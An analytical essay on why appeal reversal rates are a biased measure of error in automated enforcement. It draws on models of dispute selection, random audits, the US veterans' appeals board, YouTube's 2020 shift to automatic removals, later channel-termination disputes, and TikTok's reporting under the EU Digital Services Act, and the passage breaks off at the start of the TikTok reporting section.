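# What appeal reversal rates reveal about error in automated enforcement at scale

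## What appeals can and cannot show about wrongful sanctions

Online platforms, ride-hailing companies and some government agencies use software to look for signs that someone has broken their rules. In many cases the software also imposes a sanction, which is a penalty on a user or worker, such as removing a video, banning an account or cutting a driver off from work. Automated enforcement means that software detects the supposed violation and imposes the sanction without a person deciding first. When a gig platform closes or suspends a worker's account, ending their access to work there, this is usually called deactivation.

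Most automated enforcement systems let the sanctioned person appeal. Platforms publish how many appeals they receive and how many they grant, and outsiders often have little other evidence of how often the software was wrong. Over two years, users in the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions through internal complaints, the term in EU law for appeals to the platform itself. The platforms overturned roughly 30 percent of those decisions, according to European Commission figures cited in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026).

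People who appeal are not a random sample of people who receive sanctions, so the share of all sanctions that are wrong could be far lower than the 30 percent reversal rate or, in principle, higher.

### From detection to reversal

A case begins when software flags a post or account. The software is often a classifier, a program that scores how likely each post or account is to break a given rule, and it acts on scores above a threshold the platform sets. Innocent posts that score above the threshold are wrongly sanctioned, while violations that score below it stay up. Nobody is penalized for those missed violations, so nobody appeals, and appeals therefore provide no information about them.

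Users must also know about a sanction before they can appeal it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosting services to send users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict content, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. These notices may still go unread. Some accounts have no active owner, and a person locked out of an account may have lost the inbox where the notice went. Some sanctions cannot be appealed, so Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to publish the share of removals eligible for appeal next to the number they reverse.

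The person must then decide whether to appeal. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) examines the same problem in US government agencies. It is a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Many people with good cases never appeal because they have no lawyer or cannot afford the process. Circumstances unrelated to the merits also matter. For example, being in detention affects whether an immigrant appeals, however flawed the judge's order was.

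Some people withdraw their appeals or give up on the paperwork, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), which breaks down platforms' EU reports, has a separate category for appeals that never led to a decision. In a field experiment reported in *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023), about half of 880 users who appealed to a community's moderators had to complete an additional process. Moderators granted 42 appeals in that group and 48 in the other. The study also estimated each appeal's chance of success from the wording of the user's first message, and users with better prospects were more likely to finish the process. Its fitted equation implies that about 26 percent of users with no predicted chance of success completed it, compared with about 49 percent of users with a 30 percent chance.

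The form deterred a larger share of weak appeals than of strong ones. A platform that counted only completed appeals would therefore see the appeal success rate rise after adding such a form, even though its enforcement had not changed. But the experiment counted an appeal as successful if moderators granted it, and moderators can forgive a person who did break the rules.

Finally, an employee, a contractor, a second program or an outside body reviews the case and upholds or reverses the sanction. An outside body may also issue a default decision, ruling for the user because the platform did not supply the evidence. Nobody has looked at the content in such a case, so the reversal does not show whether the sanction was right.

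### What the measures count

Six measures come up repeatedly in this field, and people often confuse them.

| Measure | Calculation | What it takes to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Appeals ÷ sanctions | The platform's records |
| Reversal rate | Reversed decisions ÷ appeals decided | The platform's records |
| Reversals per sanction | Reversed decisions ÷ all sanctions | The platform's records |
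| Error share | Wrong sanctions ÷ all sanctions | A judgment on sanctions nobody appealed |
| Precision | 1 − error share | The same judgment |
| False-positive rate | Innocent posts or people sanctioned ÷ all innocent posts or people | That judgment, plus a count of the innocent posts or people the software left alone |

If the reviewers decide every appeal, reversals per sanction equals the appeal rate times the reversal rate.

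An error share can be interpreted only if the standard for calling a sanction wrong is stated. Agarwal and colleagues use the platform's own policy at the time of the decision. A court might use the law instead, and a lawful post can still break a platform's terms.

The false-positive rate causes the most trouble, because a company can have a tiny one and still get half its sanctions wrong. Suppose users upload 100 million posts and one in a thousand breaks a rule, which makes 100,000 violations and 99.9 million innocent posts. If the software catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly removes 0.1 percent of the innocent posts, it removes 90,000 posts rightly and 99,900 wrongly, an error share of about 53 percent. If five posts in a hundred break a rule instead, the same software removes 4.5 million posts rightly and 95,000 wrongly, and the error share drops to about 2 percent because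 violations are more common. This is why automated enforcement against rare offences tends to produce a high share of wrongful sanctions even when the technology is good.

These measures all count a mistaken sanction as one error, however much harm it does. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, training material from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), contrasts a mistaken ban on a user who left years ago with a mistaken ban on a large company that relies on the platform every day.

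### How one reversal rate can fit very different error shares

The reversal rate depends on five quantities. Let e be the error share, w the appeal rate among people the platform wrongly sanctioned, and r the appeal rate among people it rightly sanctioned. Let s be the chance that review reverses a wrong sanction, and f the chance that it reverses a right one.

Out of all sanctions, a fraction e·w are wrong and lead to an appeal, and a fraction (1 − e)·r are right and lead to an appeal. Together these make up the appeal rate. Review reverses a share s of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones, so reversals per sanction come to e·w·s + (1 − e)·r·f. The reversal rate R is the ratio of the two:

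R = [e·w·s + (1 − e)·r·f] / [e·w + (1 − e)·r]

Here are two invented platforms, each of which imposes one million sanctions.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Error share (e) | 2% | 10% |
| Appeal rate, wrongly sanctioned (w) | 30% | 10% |
| Appeal rate, rightly sanctioned (r) | 3% | 2% |
| Chance of reversing a wrong sanction (s) | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of reversing a right sanction (f) | 5% | 0% |
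| Wrong sanctions | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrong sanctions | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals against right sanctions | 29,400 | 18,000 |
| All appeals | 35,400 | 28,000 |
| Reversals | 6,270 | 5,000 |
| Reversal rate | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Reversals per sanction | 0.63% | 0.50% |

At Platform A, reviewers reverse 4,800 wrong sanctions (80 percent of 6,000) and 1,470 correct ones (5 percent of 29,400). At Platform B, they reverse 5,000 wrong sanctions and no correct ones. The reversal rates are almost identical, and Platform B looks slightly better on reversals per sanction, even though it makes five times as many mistakes. Most of its errors are missing from the published figures because its users rarely appeal and its reviewers catch only half of the mistakes that reach them. Platform B leaves 95,000 wrong sanctions in place, compared with 15,200 at Platform A.

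The ratio of w to r matters most. The odds that an appeal comes from a wrongly sanctioned person equal the odds that a sanction was wrong, multiplied by w/r. Platform A issues one wrong sanction for every 49 right ones, but wrongly sanctioned people are ten times as likely to appeal, so the ratio of wrong to right sanctions among appeals is 10 to 49. Platform B issues one wrong sanction for every 9 right ones, and wrongly sanctioned people are five times as likely to appeal, so the ratio among appeals is 5 to 9. Platform A's reviewers are also more generous, which closes most of the remaining gap in reversal rates.

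The platform can observe two quantities here, the appeal rate and the reversal rate, but there are five unknowns. R equals the error share only when guilty and innocent people appeal equally often (w = r) and review never errs (s = 1 and f = 0).

R can also change while e stays the same. Suppose Platform A replaces its appeal form with a single button, and the share of rightly sanctioned people who appeal rises from 3 to 9 percent. Appeals rise to 94,200, reversals rise to 9,210, and the reversal rate falls from 17.7 to 9.8 percent. A press officer could claim that mistakes had nearly halved, though the software made the same mistakes as before.

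### Which disputes people fight

How far w exceeds r depends on how people choose which decisions to contest. Legal scholars have studied a version of this question since *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), which modeled which lawsuits go to trial and which settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model and its later history.

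Each dispute sits somewhere on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and the defendant wins every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where the case lies. Each makes an estimate, with some random error, and works out from it the probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to cover the added cost of a trial:

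P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is their combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake.

This condition makes close cases more likely to go to trial. Suppose the parties' estimates lie one standard deviation apart, where a standard deviation is the typical size of an estimating error. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win at 50 percent and the defendant puts it at 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, and a trial is likely. If the plaintiff's estimate lies two standard deviations on the losing side, the probabilities are about 2 and 0.1 percent. The gap is only about 2 points, and the parties settle. The better the parties predict, the closer the tried cases are to the standard,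 with about half on each side. Plaintiffs then win about 50 percent of trials, whatever the legal standard is and however strong or weak disputes are overall.

Nearly all studies that check trial win rates find a figure other than the 50 percent prediction that made the paper famous. Hylton showed that when one party knows more about the case than the other, the better-informed party tends to win more often, and Shavell proved that any win rate is possible under such conditions. Priest and Klein had also assumed that about 99 percent of American cases settle, because only about one percent reach trial. This ignored the cases that judges end on motions. A better estimate of the settlement rate is around two-thirds, far from the conditions the prediction requires. However, *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) proved that, under the original assumptions, the win rate does converge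 on 50 percent as the parties' predictions become perfect. An earlier study by Waldfogel found win rates close to 50 percent where trials were rare.

The simpler claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. Studdert and Mello had experts review settled and tried medical malpractice files. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for claims that did not. Klerman tested the claim on thirteenth-century criminal cases brought by private accusers, where for a while judges took jury verdicts even after the parties had settled. Juries convicted 82 percent of defendants in the cases the parties fought and 37 percent in the cases they had settled. A set of New York City injury cases is an exception, with little or no sign of selection.

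The malpractice and medieval results differ, with weak claims going to trial in one and strong claims in the other. So it is not safe to assume that people who contest a decision mostly have good cases.

Appeals against a platform lack most features of the model. There is no bargaining, the user alone decides whether to proceed, and an appeal often takes only a few minutes. So there is no reason to expect reversal rates to settle near 50 percent, and a rate near 50 percent would not show that the system was in balance. Appealing makes sense when the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the account or post, exceeds the trouble. If someone's income depends on the account, they have good reason to appeal even if they know they broke the rule, and r rises towards w. If the sanction is one deleted comment, most wronged people don't appeal. The same software, with the same error share,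 could therefore produce quite different reversal rates for account bans and comment deletions.

Priest and Klein also concluded that selection is so strong that win rates reveal nothing about the law or the judges. Klerman and Lee disagree, arguing that selection is only partial in practice, so comparisons between decision-makers or over time can still be informative. Ho and colleagues likewise advise agencies to look for the judges, issues and fact patterns that produce an unusual share of successful appeals. On a platform, a jump in reversals for one rule in one language just after a software update would be worth investigating, provided the appeal form and the reviewers' instructions stayed the same.

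### Reversals as a minimum

Appeals can set a minimum for the error share more firmly than they can estimate the share itself. If review never reverses a right sanction (f = 0), every reversal corrects a wrongful one, so the error share must be at least as large as reversals per sanction. At Platform B this minimum is 0.5 percent, which is correct but not very helpful because the true share is 10 percent.

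Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, formalize this argument in a theoretical paper that uses no Meta data. Their central observation is that an estimate is valid only if the people who appeal resemble those who do not, while a minimum is valid either way. If fewer people appeal, the minimum becomes smaller and less useful, but not false. A count taken halfway through the appeal window is also still a minimum.

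They illustrate this with a platform that makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them, and had promised in advance that no more than 3 percent would be wrong. The reversals alone are 4.7 percent of removals. For the platform to have kept its promise, at least 17,000 of the reversals, or about 36.2 percent, would have to be something other than admissions of error.

That last condition is the main problem. A platform that restores a post whenever the reviewer has any doubt will restore many posts that did break the rules. A user may also prove on appeal that they hold the licence to a song, and whether the original removal was a mistake then depends on whether it is judged by what the software could have known. Rules can change between the sanction and the review, so a post forbidden in March may be allowed in June. Platforms also sometimes reinstate people out of goodwill, for instance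 after a first offence or a complaint in the press, without conceding an error.

Reversals of right sanctions do not always invalidate the minimum. At Platform A, 1,470 of the 6,270 reversals, or 23 percent, went to people who had broken the rules, but 0.63 percent is still well below the true 2 percent. The minimum holds as long as (1 − e)·r·f is no larger than e·(1 − w·s), meaning that reversals of right sanctions do not outnumber the wrong sanctions left standing. It fails when the software is very accurate, so the reasons reviewers grant appeals matter more as accuracy improves. If Platform A's error share were 0.1 percent and nothing else changed, review would reverse 240 wrong sanctions and about 1,500 right ones, and reversals per sanction would be 0.17 percent, well above the true error share.

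Bookkeeping can also invalidate the minimum. The reversals must be of sanctions counted in the denominator, and dividing this month's reversals by this month's sanctions does not guarantee that. Some databases also mix successful appeals with bulk restorations made after an engineer rolls back a faulty classifier. When reversals seem to exceed a platform's declared error, Agarwal and colleagues think a mismatch of this kind is the most likely explanation and should be ruled out first. To address the other explanations, they suggest that platforms either have reviewers re-examine a sample of granted appeals without knowing the outcome, or publish the share of non-genuine reversals at which the finding would no longer hold, as with the 36.2 percent above.

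The minimum also creates a bad incentive because a platform can lower it by granting fewer appeals. The EU's DSA currently leaves room for this. It requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated tools, but it does not define how to calculate accuracy or require a target set in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that no appeal overturned. The figure would then improve every time the platform refused a complaint, and complaint data could never contradict it. A low count of reversals is therefore not evidence that the software works well.

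### Random audits

Learning about the sanctions nobody appealed requires reviewing some of them. In a random audit, reviewers judge a sample drawn from all sanctions, appealed or not. Because the cases are chosen at random, w and r no longer matter. If the reviewers judge correctly, an audit of 2,000 sanctions at each platform would find about 40 mistakes (2%) at Platform A and about 200 (10%) at Platform B, with margins of error of roughly 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points. The audit would clearly distinguish the two platforms, even though their reversal rates looked the same.

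When errors are rare, auditors spend nearly all their time confirming correct decisions. Ho and colleagues describe a remedy called stratified sampling, in which the auditor draws more cases from the categories where mistakes seem likely and still samples at random within each category. Small languages and rarely used rules may have too few cases for a useful estimate. An audit of sanctions also does not cover violations that the software missed, which require a separate sample of posts it left alone.

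The harder problem is who labels the sample. A platform's auditors usually share its rulebook and training with the people who built the software and the people who decide appeals. If all of them misread a policy in the same way, the audit overstates precision and fewer appeals succeed, so the two sources agree even though both are wrong. The error share also depends heavily on whether auditors mark a decision wrong only when it is indefensible or whenever they would have decided otherwise. Individual reviewers differ as well. Ho and colleagues cite two Social Security judges in the same office, with the same kind of claimants, one of whom granted 89 percent of claims and the other 19 percent.

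Auditors may also have less information than the software had. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used Twitter suspensions as a measure of enforcement. Twitter might have suspended people for something other than the tweets labelled for the study, so the study collected everything those users posted during one 24-hour period in September 2022. The suspended accounts were newer, had lower standing, and had more flagged content in their other tweets than the accounts that were not suspended. An auditor who saw only one harmless tweet from such an account might record a wrongful suspension when other tweets were the reason for it.

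Agarwal and colleagues built a check that raises an alarm when reversals exceed the highest number of errors consistent with the audit, but they showed that it does not measure enforcement quality. If enforcement gets worse and the audit is working, the audit's upper limit rises too, and reversals stay below it. An alarm means that either the audit's limit was below the true number of errors or one of the assumptions behind the count failed. Agarwal and colleagues also reject an older method, borrowed from population counts, that estimates total errors from the overlap between the mistakes auditors find and the mistakes appeals uncover. That method requires the two to be independent, but an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to draw an appeal and to strike an auditor as wrong.

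### Evidence from mass adjudication

In one setting, which involves human judges, researchers could compare a random audit with later appeals of the same decisions. American agencies decide huge numbers of individual claims, a practice lawyers call mass adjudication. Social Security's judges alone decided 629,337 disability claims in 2013, nearly 540 each, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018). The Board of Veterans' Appeals does similar work for veterans whose benefit claims the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has refused. A veteran who loses there can appeal to an independent court, the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

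For more than fifteen years, the Board had staff attorneys check a random sample of about 5 percent of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could fix it before the decision went out. The Board used the results to publish an accuracy rate. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) used data on more than 500,000 cases and treated the random selection as an experiment. Veterans appealed the reviewed decisions as often as the others, and the court sent them back just as often. A companion paper (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) argues from internal records that the lack of improvement was probably by design, because pursuing a high accuracy figure worked against correcting errors.

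Because appeals are a biased sample, the court's reversal rate does not measure the Board's overall error. Randomisation still allows a fair comparison between the reviewed and unreviewed groups. Veterans in both groups had, on average, equally strong cases and the same inclination to appeal, so the bias was the same in each, and a difference between them would have been evidence that review had an effect. There was no appreciable difference in either appeals or reversals.

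*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by Daniel Ho and David Marcus, two of the researchers, summarises the comparison for general readers. The Board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018. Its reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions, and when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time. Selection explains some of that last figure, because veterans presumably take their better cases to court, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for decisions that went unappealed. But selection cannot explain why the reviewers found defective reasoning less often than the court, since both assessed the same decisions. They applied different standards.

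The pattern continued after the researchers' data ended. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled decisions under its newer appeals procedure in fiscal year 2022, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, wholly or in part, over 80 percent of the cases veterans appealed. The Board's reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and a majority of the review team and its chief had to agree on each one. The Board could not produce its original error counts for two of the four years.

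The Board's reply is partly right. The court rarely reverses a decision outright. It usually remands the case, or sends it back for more work, and about three-quarters of the reasons for remand concern an inadequate explanation. Many remands come out of mediation in which no judge examines the case. A badly explained refusal may still be correct, so the remand rate would overstate the share of wrong outcomes even if veterans appealed at random. Curda answers that errors exist whether or not the court reverses, and that when the VA and the veteran jointly ask for a remand, the VA is generally admitting a factual or legal mistake or a need for more information. That seems a fair criticism of the Board's 91.9 percent, which leaves out every debatable mistake, but the 80 percent figure still does not measure how often decisions are wrong.

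These were human judges working through files that often ran to thousands of pages, and an independent court could review their decisions. Most platform appeals go back to the company that imposed the sanction, so platforms have no direct counterpart to the gap between auditor and court unless an outside body reviews the same decisions. Ho and colleagues report, from the earlier study of the Board, that errors were about as common in the decisions nobody appealed as in the caseload as a whole, and this finding does carry over to platforms.

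ACUS's *Draft Recommendations for Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) caution agencies that appealed cases may not be representative of all their decisions. Due process, the U.S. constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, has mostly meant giving each person a chance to be heard, which helps only those able to use it. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process must also cover the processes that courts design to keep large numbers of decisions accurate.

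## YouTube's automatic removals in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube to abruptly change how it removed videos, which accidentally created the closest thing to an experiment on a large platform.

Until then, people had checked most of what the software flagged. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* describe two main exceptions in which software acts alone: spam, and re-uploads of videos that reviewers have already judged. According to the same FAQs, a channel's first violation brings a warning and the next a strike, which stops the channel from posting for a week. Three strikes within 90 days close the channel.

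On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that it was sending staff home and that software would start removing some videos without human review. It warned that some of these videos might not break any rule. It said it would issue strikes only when it had high confidence in a violation, and that people would still decide appeals, though more slowly.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (August 2020) explains that the company chose to "cast a wider net" rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and it acknowledged removing more innocent videos in those areas as a result.

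### The two quarters

The commonly cited figures are correct. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* compares the two quarters. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives the exact second-quarter total, and MyJoyOnline (2020) gives the exact appeal counts. The last three rows can be derived from the first three.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
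|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11,401,696 |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeal rate | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% |
| Reversals per sanction | 0.67% | 1.41% |

YouTube's own figures show that removals rose 87 percent from the first quarter of 2020 to the second, although the company said they more than doubled. The first quarter was also a low starting point, about two million removals below normal according to WARC, a marketing research company. Compared with the second quarter of 2019, when Neowin's figure is 8,988,500, removals rose by only 27 percent.

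The reversal rates are approximate because Google divides the reinstatements made in a quarter by the appeals received in it, and some appeals are decided in a later quarter. Delayed reviews from March probably pushed some first-quarter reinstatements into the second, but this cannot explain the whole jump. At the first quarter's success rate, the second quarter's 325,439 appeals would have produced about 80,000 reinstatements. Adding a backlog equal to all 41,000 of the first quarter's reinstatements would still leave about 40,000 unexplained.

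The 25 percent reversal rate in the first quarter of 2020 was not unusually low. Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported 5.9 million removals, 108,779 appeals and 23,471 reinstatements for the last quarter of 2019, a reversal rate of 22 percent. Google later revised that quarter's reinstatements because it had wrongly counted some videos as restored, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Engadget took the low rate as a sign that appeals were failing creators, but the rate could also be low because most removals were correct.

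### Whether the error share rose

YouTube's admission is the best evidence that its error rate rose when it relied on automatic removals in 2020. The appeal figures are consistent with the admission, but they are little help in estimating the size of the increase.

Reversals per sanction would rise in proportion to the share of sanctions that were mistaken if wrongly sanctioned uploaders were equally likely to appeal in both quarters, reviewers were equally likely to rule in their favor, and reviewers never restored a video that broke the rules. On those assumptions, the mistaken share roughly doubled, but all three are doubtful.

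Withholding strikes gave uploaders less reason to appeal, because they stood to lose only the video and not the channel. MyJoyOnline reports that three-quarters of the videos YouTube removed that spring had ten views or fewer. Unsuccessful appeals fell from 2.0 to 1.4 percent of removals, as one would expect if people with weak cases had stopped appealing. Some people with good cases probably stopped too, in which case the error share more than doubled.

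The same fall in unsuccessful appeals could also mean that a much larger share of removals were mistaken, which would be more alarming. If both groups' appeal rates stayed constant and reviewers made no mistakes, the only error shares that fit the counts are 21 percent in the first quarter and 45 percent in the second. Wronged uploaders would then have been hardly more likely to appeal than rule-breakers (3.2 against 2.6 percent). The withheld strikes make constant appeal rates hard to believe, so 45 percent is not a good estimate. But the published counts alone cannot exclude it, and the minimum error share they support is only 1.4 percent.

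Changes in review could have pushed reversals up without any change in the error share. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, and the mistakes were probably easier to spot. In ordinary times, a wrongful removal has often already got past one reviewer, so it tends to be a close call, and a second reviewer may well agree with the first. In spring 2020, the appeal was often the first time a person had looked at the video, and software makes mistakes that a person notices at once. But for better review to explain the whole increase, reviewers would have had to catch no more than 48 percent of the wrongful removals that reached them in the first quarter (0.67 ÷ 1.41, assuming they caught every one in the second). That would be a poor record for the senior reviewers who handle appeals, and nothing YouTube has published suggests it.

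The mix of videos changed as well. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for promoting violence and extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason and made up a third of the total. YouTube says removals for child safety and for violence and extremism together more than tripled, so they account for roughly 60 percent or more of the additional removals. If the software had always been less accurate in these two categories, the overall share of mistaken removals would have risen even with no change in accuracy within each category. Google warns against reading quarterly changes as improvements or declines in its processes, since outside events and the number of users also affect the counts.

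Most of these complications affect the size of the rise rather than its direction, and I would not expect them to contradict YouTube's own account of what it did. But they limit how much can be blamed on automation. YouTube removed the human check and lowered the bar for removal at the same time, and the data cannot separate the effects of the two changes. If it had taken the cautious option and let software act only on the clearest cases, the reversal rate might have hardly moved.

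The true number of wrongful removals was probably far above 161,000. YouTube says that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers find that millions of videos flagged by software break no rules. If the software had removed one million such videos in the second quarter, the error share would have been about 9 percent, six times the minimum.

YouTube could have estimated how often its removals were wrong by having people review a random sample of them. It regularly does this with viewed videos to estimate what share of views go to videos it should have removed, though staff shortages disrupted that work in late March and early April. The enforcement report includes no such review of removed videos.

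### After the reviewers returned

Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times in September 2020 that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. The newspaper wrote in its headline, quoted in the blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), that the machines had "over-censored borderline content". The return was only partial, and in April 2021 YouTube (2021) was still telling users that it would keep relying more on technology because of rising infections.

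Removals later fell to just over 4.4 million in the second quarter of 2022, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. They then rose again, and Google's *Transparency Center* lists more than 20.7 million for the second half of 2025, or about 10 million a quarter, close to the 2020 record.

The latest worldwide appeal counts available come from two consecutive quarters, most likely the last two of 2024, in Google's *Transparency Report*.

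| | Probably July–September 2024 | Probably October–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 9,116,182 | 9,456,987 |
| Appeals | 369,398 | 482,453 |
| Videos reinstated | 46,372 | 72,301 |
| Appeal rate | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Reversal rate | 13% | 15% |
| Reversals per sanction | 0.51% | 0.76% |

Uploaders appealed almost twice as often as in early 2020, so reversals per sanction rose slightly even though the reversal rate on appeals fell from 25 percent to 15 percent.

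Google also publishes the share of removed videos that its software flagged first, which was 95 percent in the second quarter of 2020 and 97 percent in late 2024. The share includes videos that a person then checked as well as those that software removed alone, so it would have missed most of what changed in 2020, although commentators sometimes treat it as a measure of automation.

### Who decides channel terminations

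These appeal figures cover only individual videos. In the same late-2024 quarter, Google also closed 4,822,176 channels, which took down another 54.2 million videos, nearly six times as many as it removed individually. Its report does not include the number of appeals against channel closures, although closure is YouTube's most severe sanction. About 87 percent of the closures were for spam and scams, which software can act on without a reviewer.

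In autumn 2025, creators began to argue that software was also rejecting their appeals. The dispute started with technology channels, after YouTube removed some tutorials that it had allowed for years. *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials* (Belanger, 2025) reported that YouTube denied automation was responsible. Enderman, a creator with 350,000 subscribers, then lost a channel after YouTube linked it to an unrelated banned account. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* could not establish whether a person had looked at the case. Within a day of the complaint, YouTube restored another channel that it had closed over the same supposed link.

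YouTube's support account said on 8 November that people review appeals manually. Creators replied with screenshots of rejections that had arrived within minutes. Nani Josh, an animator with 650,000 subscribers, said his took five minutes, according to PPC Land. PiunikaWeb (2025) wrote that YouTube had admitted to using AI to help process appeals. But the evidence users had gathered was about the customer-service software behind YouTube's support messages, and a company can automate a letter about a decision a person made. YouTube also reviews only one appeal per closure and answers any further attempt with a template, which explains some instant replies but not a quick rejection of a first appeal. YouTube has not published how long its staff spend on each appeal.

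On 13 November YouTube said its staff had re-examined hundreds of channel closures raised on social media, upholding the vast majority, overturning a handful and finding no bugs, according to PPC Land. This is some evidence against the claim that software was closing legitimate channels on a huge scale, since public complaints should include many of the worst mistakes. But YouTube gave no exact numbers, and its own staff reviewed the cases under the same rules.

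A case the following month showed how a mistake can survive review. On 9 December YouTube closed the channel of SplashPlate, who makes Pokémon videos, accusing him of evading an earlier ban. Another channel had copied one of his videos, watermark included, and the system apparently identified him as the copier. YouTube's support account told him the decision was final, but YouTube reversed it a day later, after the case drew wide attention. A creator with a small audience would have had much less chance of getting another review.

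Mohan, by then YouTube's chief executive, defended AI moderation that week, saying it improved "literally every week". Josh pointed out that YouTube had closed more than 12 million channels between January and September 2025. *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025* (Glaze, 2025) reports the company's reply that it had closed 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone. YouTube attributed the latest quarter's closures to a financial scam from Southeast Asia and said that a single scam account could own hundreds of channels. It also said that human reviewers had confirmed the closure of Josh's channel.

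The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Most of the 12 million closed channels surely did not belong to creators in the ordinary sense. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because Google changed its method in the second quarter of 2025 and now counts a channel only once however many violations it has. Mass-produced scam channels also reduce the share of closures that are mistakes without making a legitimate channel less likely to be wrongly closed. If one closure in a thousand were wrong, YouTube would have wrongly closed 12,000 channels in nine months. YouTube did not say how many closures it overturns on appeal, as Creator Handbook noted, so outsiders cannot calculate even a minimum number of mistakes.

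In 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views in a campaign against low-quality AI videos. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported complaints from people who make their own videos but never appear on camera. In October, YouTube began testing a way for some channels accused of spam to avoid closure. Their owners can either fix or delete the offending videos within 30 days, or delete everything and keep their subscribers, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*. A wrongly accused owner who takes the second option loses every video, but YouTube records neither a termination nor a reversal.

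## TikTok and internal complaints under European Union law

YouTube chooses which appeal figures to publish worldwide, and it leaves out appeals against channel closures. Platforms have less choice in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how they explain sanctions, handle appeals and report the results. TikTok's figures under this law seem to contradict each other. For the second half of 2025, it reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions were correct, yet it reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions that users complained about.

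### What the law requires

The DSA allows automated enforcement. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, answering a question about changes at TikTok for the European Commission, said that the law sets no specific level of resources for moderation (Virkkunen, 2025). It does require platforms to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and to be open about automation.

Under Article 17, the statement of reasons for each sanction must be clear and specific, but in practice the reasons can be very general. When TikTok removed a post as misinformation in May 2026, its explanation in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) opened with the company's general case for banning harmful misinformation rather than anything about the post. The user may have received more detail than the public database holds. But GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argued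 in a complaint against TikTok that users often cannot tell why a post broke the rules or why TikTok suspended their account, and so cannot argue against the decision. Vague reasons also lower the reversal rate, even if the software makes as many mistakes as before, because people who don't know why they were sanctioned are poor judges of whether an appeal would succeed, so wrongly and rightly sanctioned users appeal at more similar rates.

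Article 20 gives users at least six months to file a free internal complaint. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not rely on automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

The law does not specify how good the review has to be. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals make it hard for users to explain themselves or supply supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals. If the Commission is right, Meta's reviewers miss mistakes that a short note from the user would have revealed.

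Article 15 contains the duty to publish accuracy indicators for automated tools, which the largest platforms must break down by language.

### The harmonised reports

Until 2025 each platform chose its own format and categories, which made the reports hard to compare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for data from 1 July 2025 onward. The largest platforms published their first reports using the template in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025.

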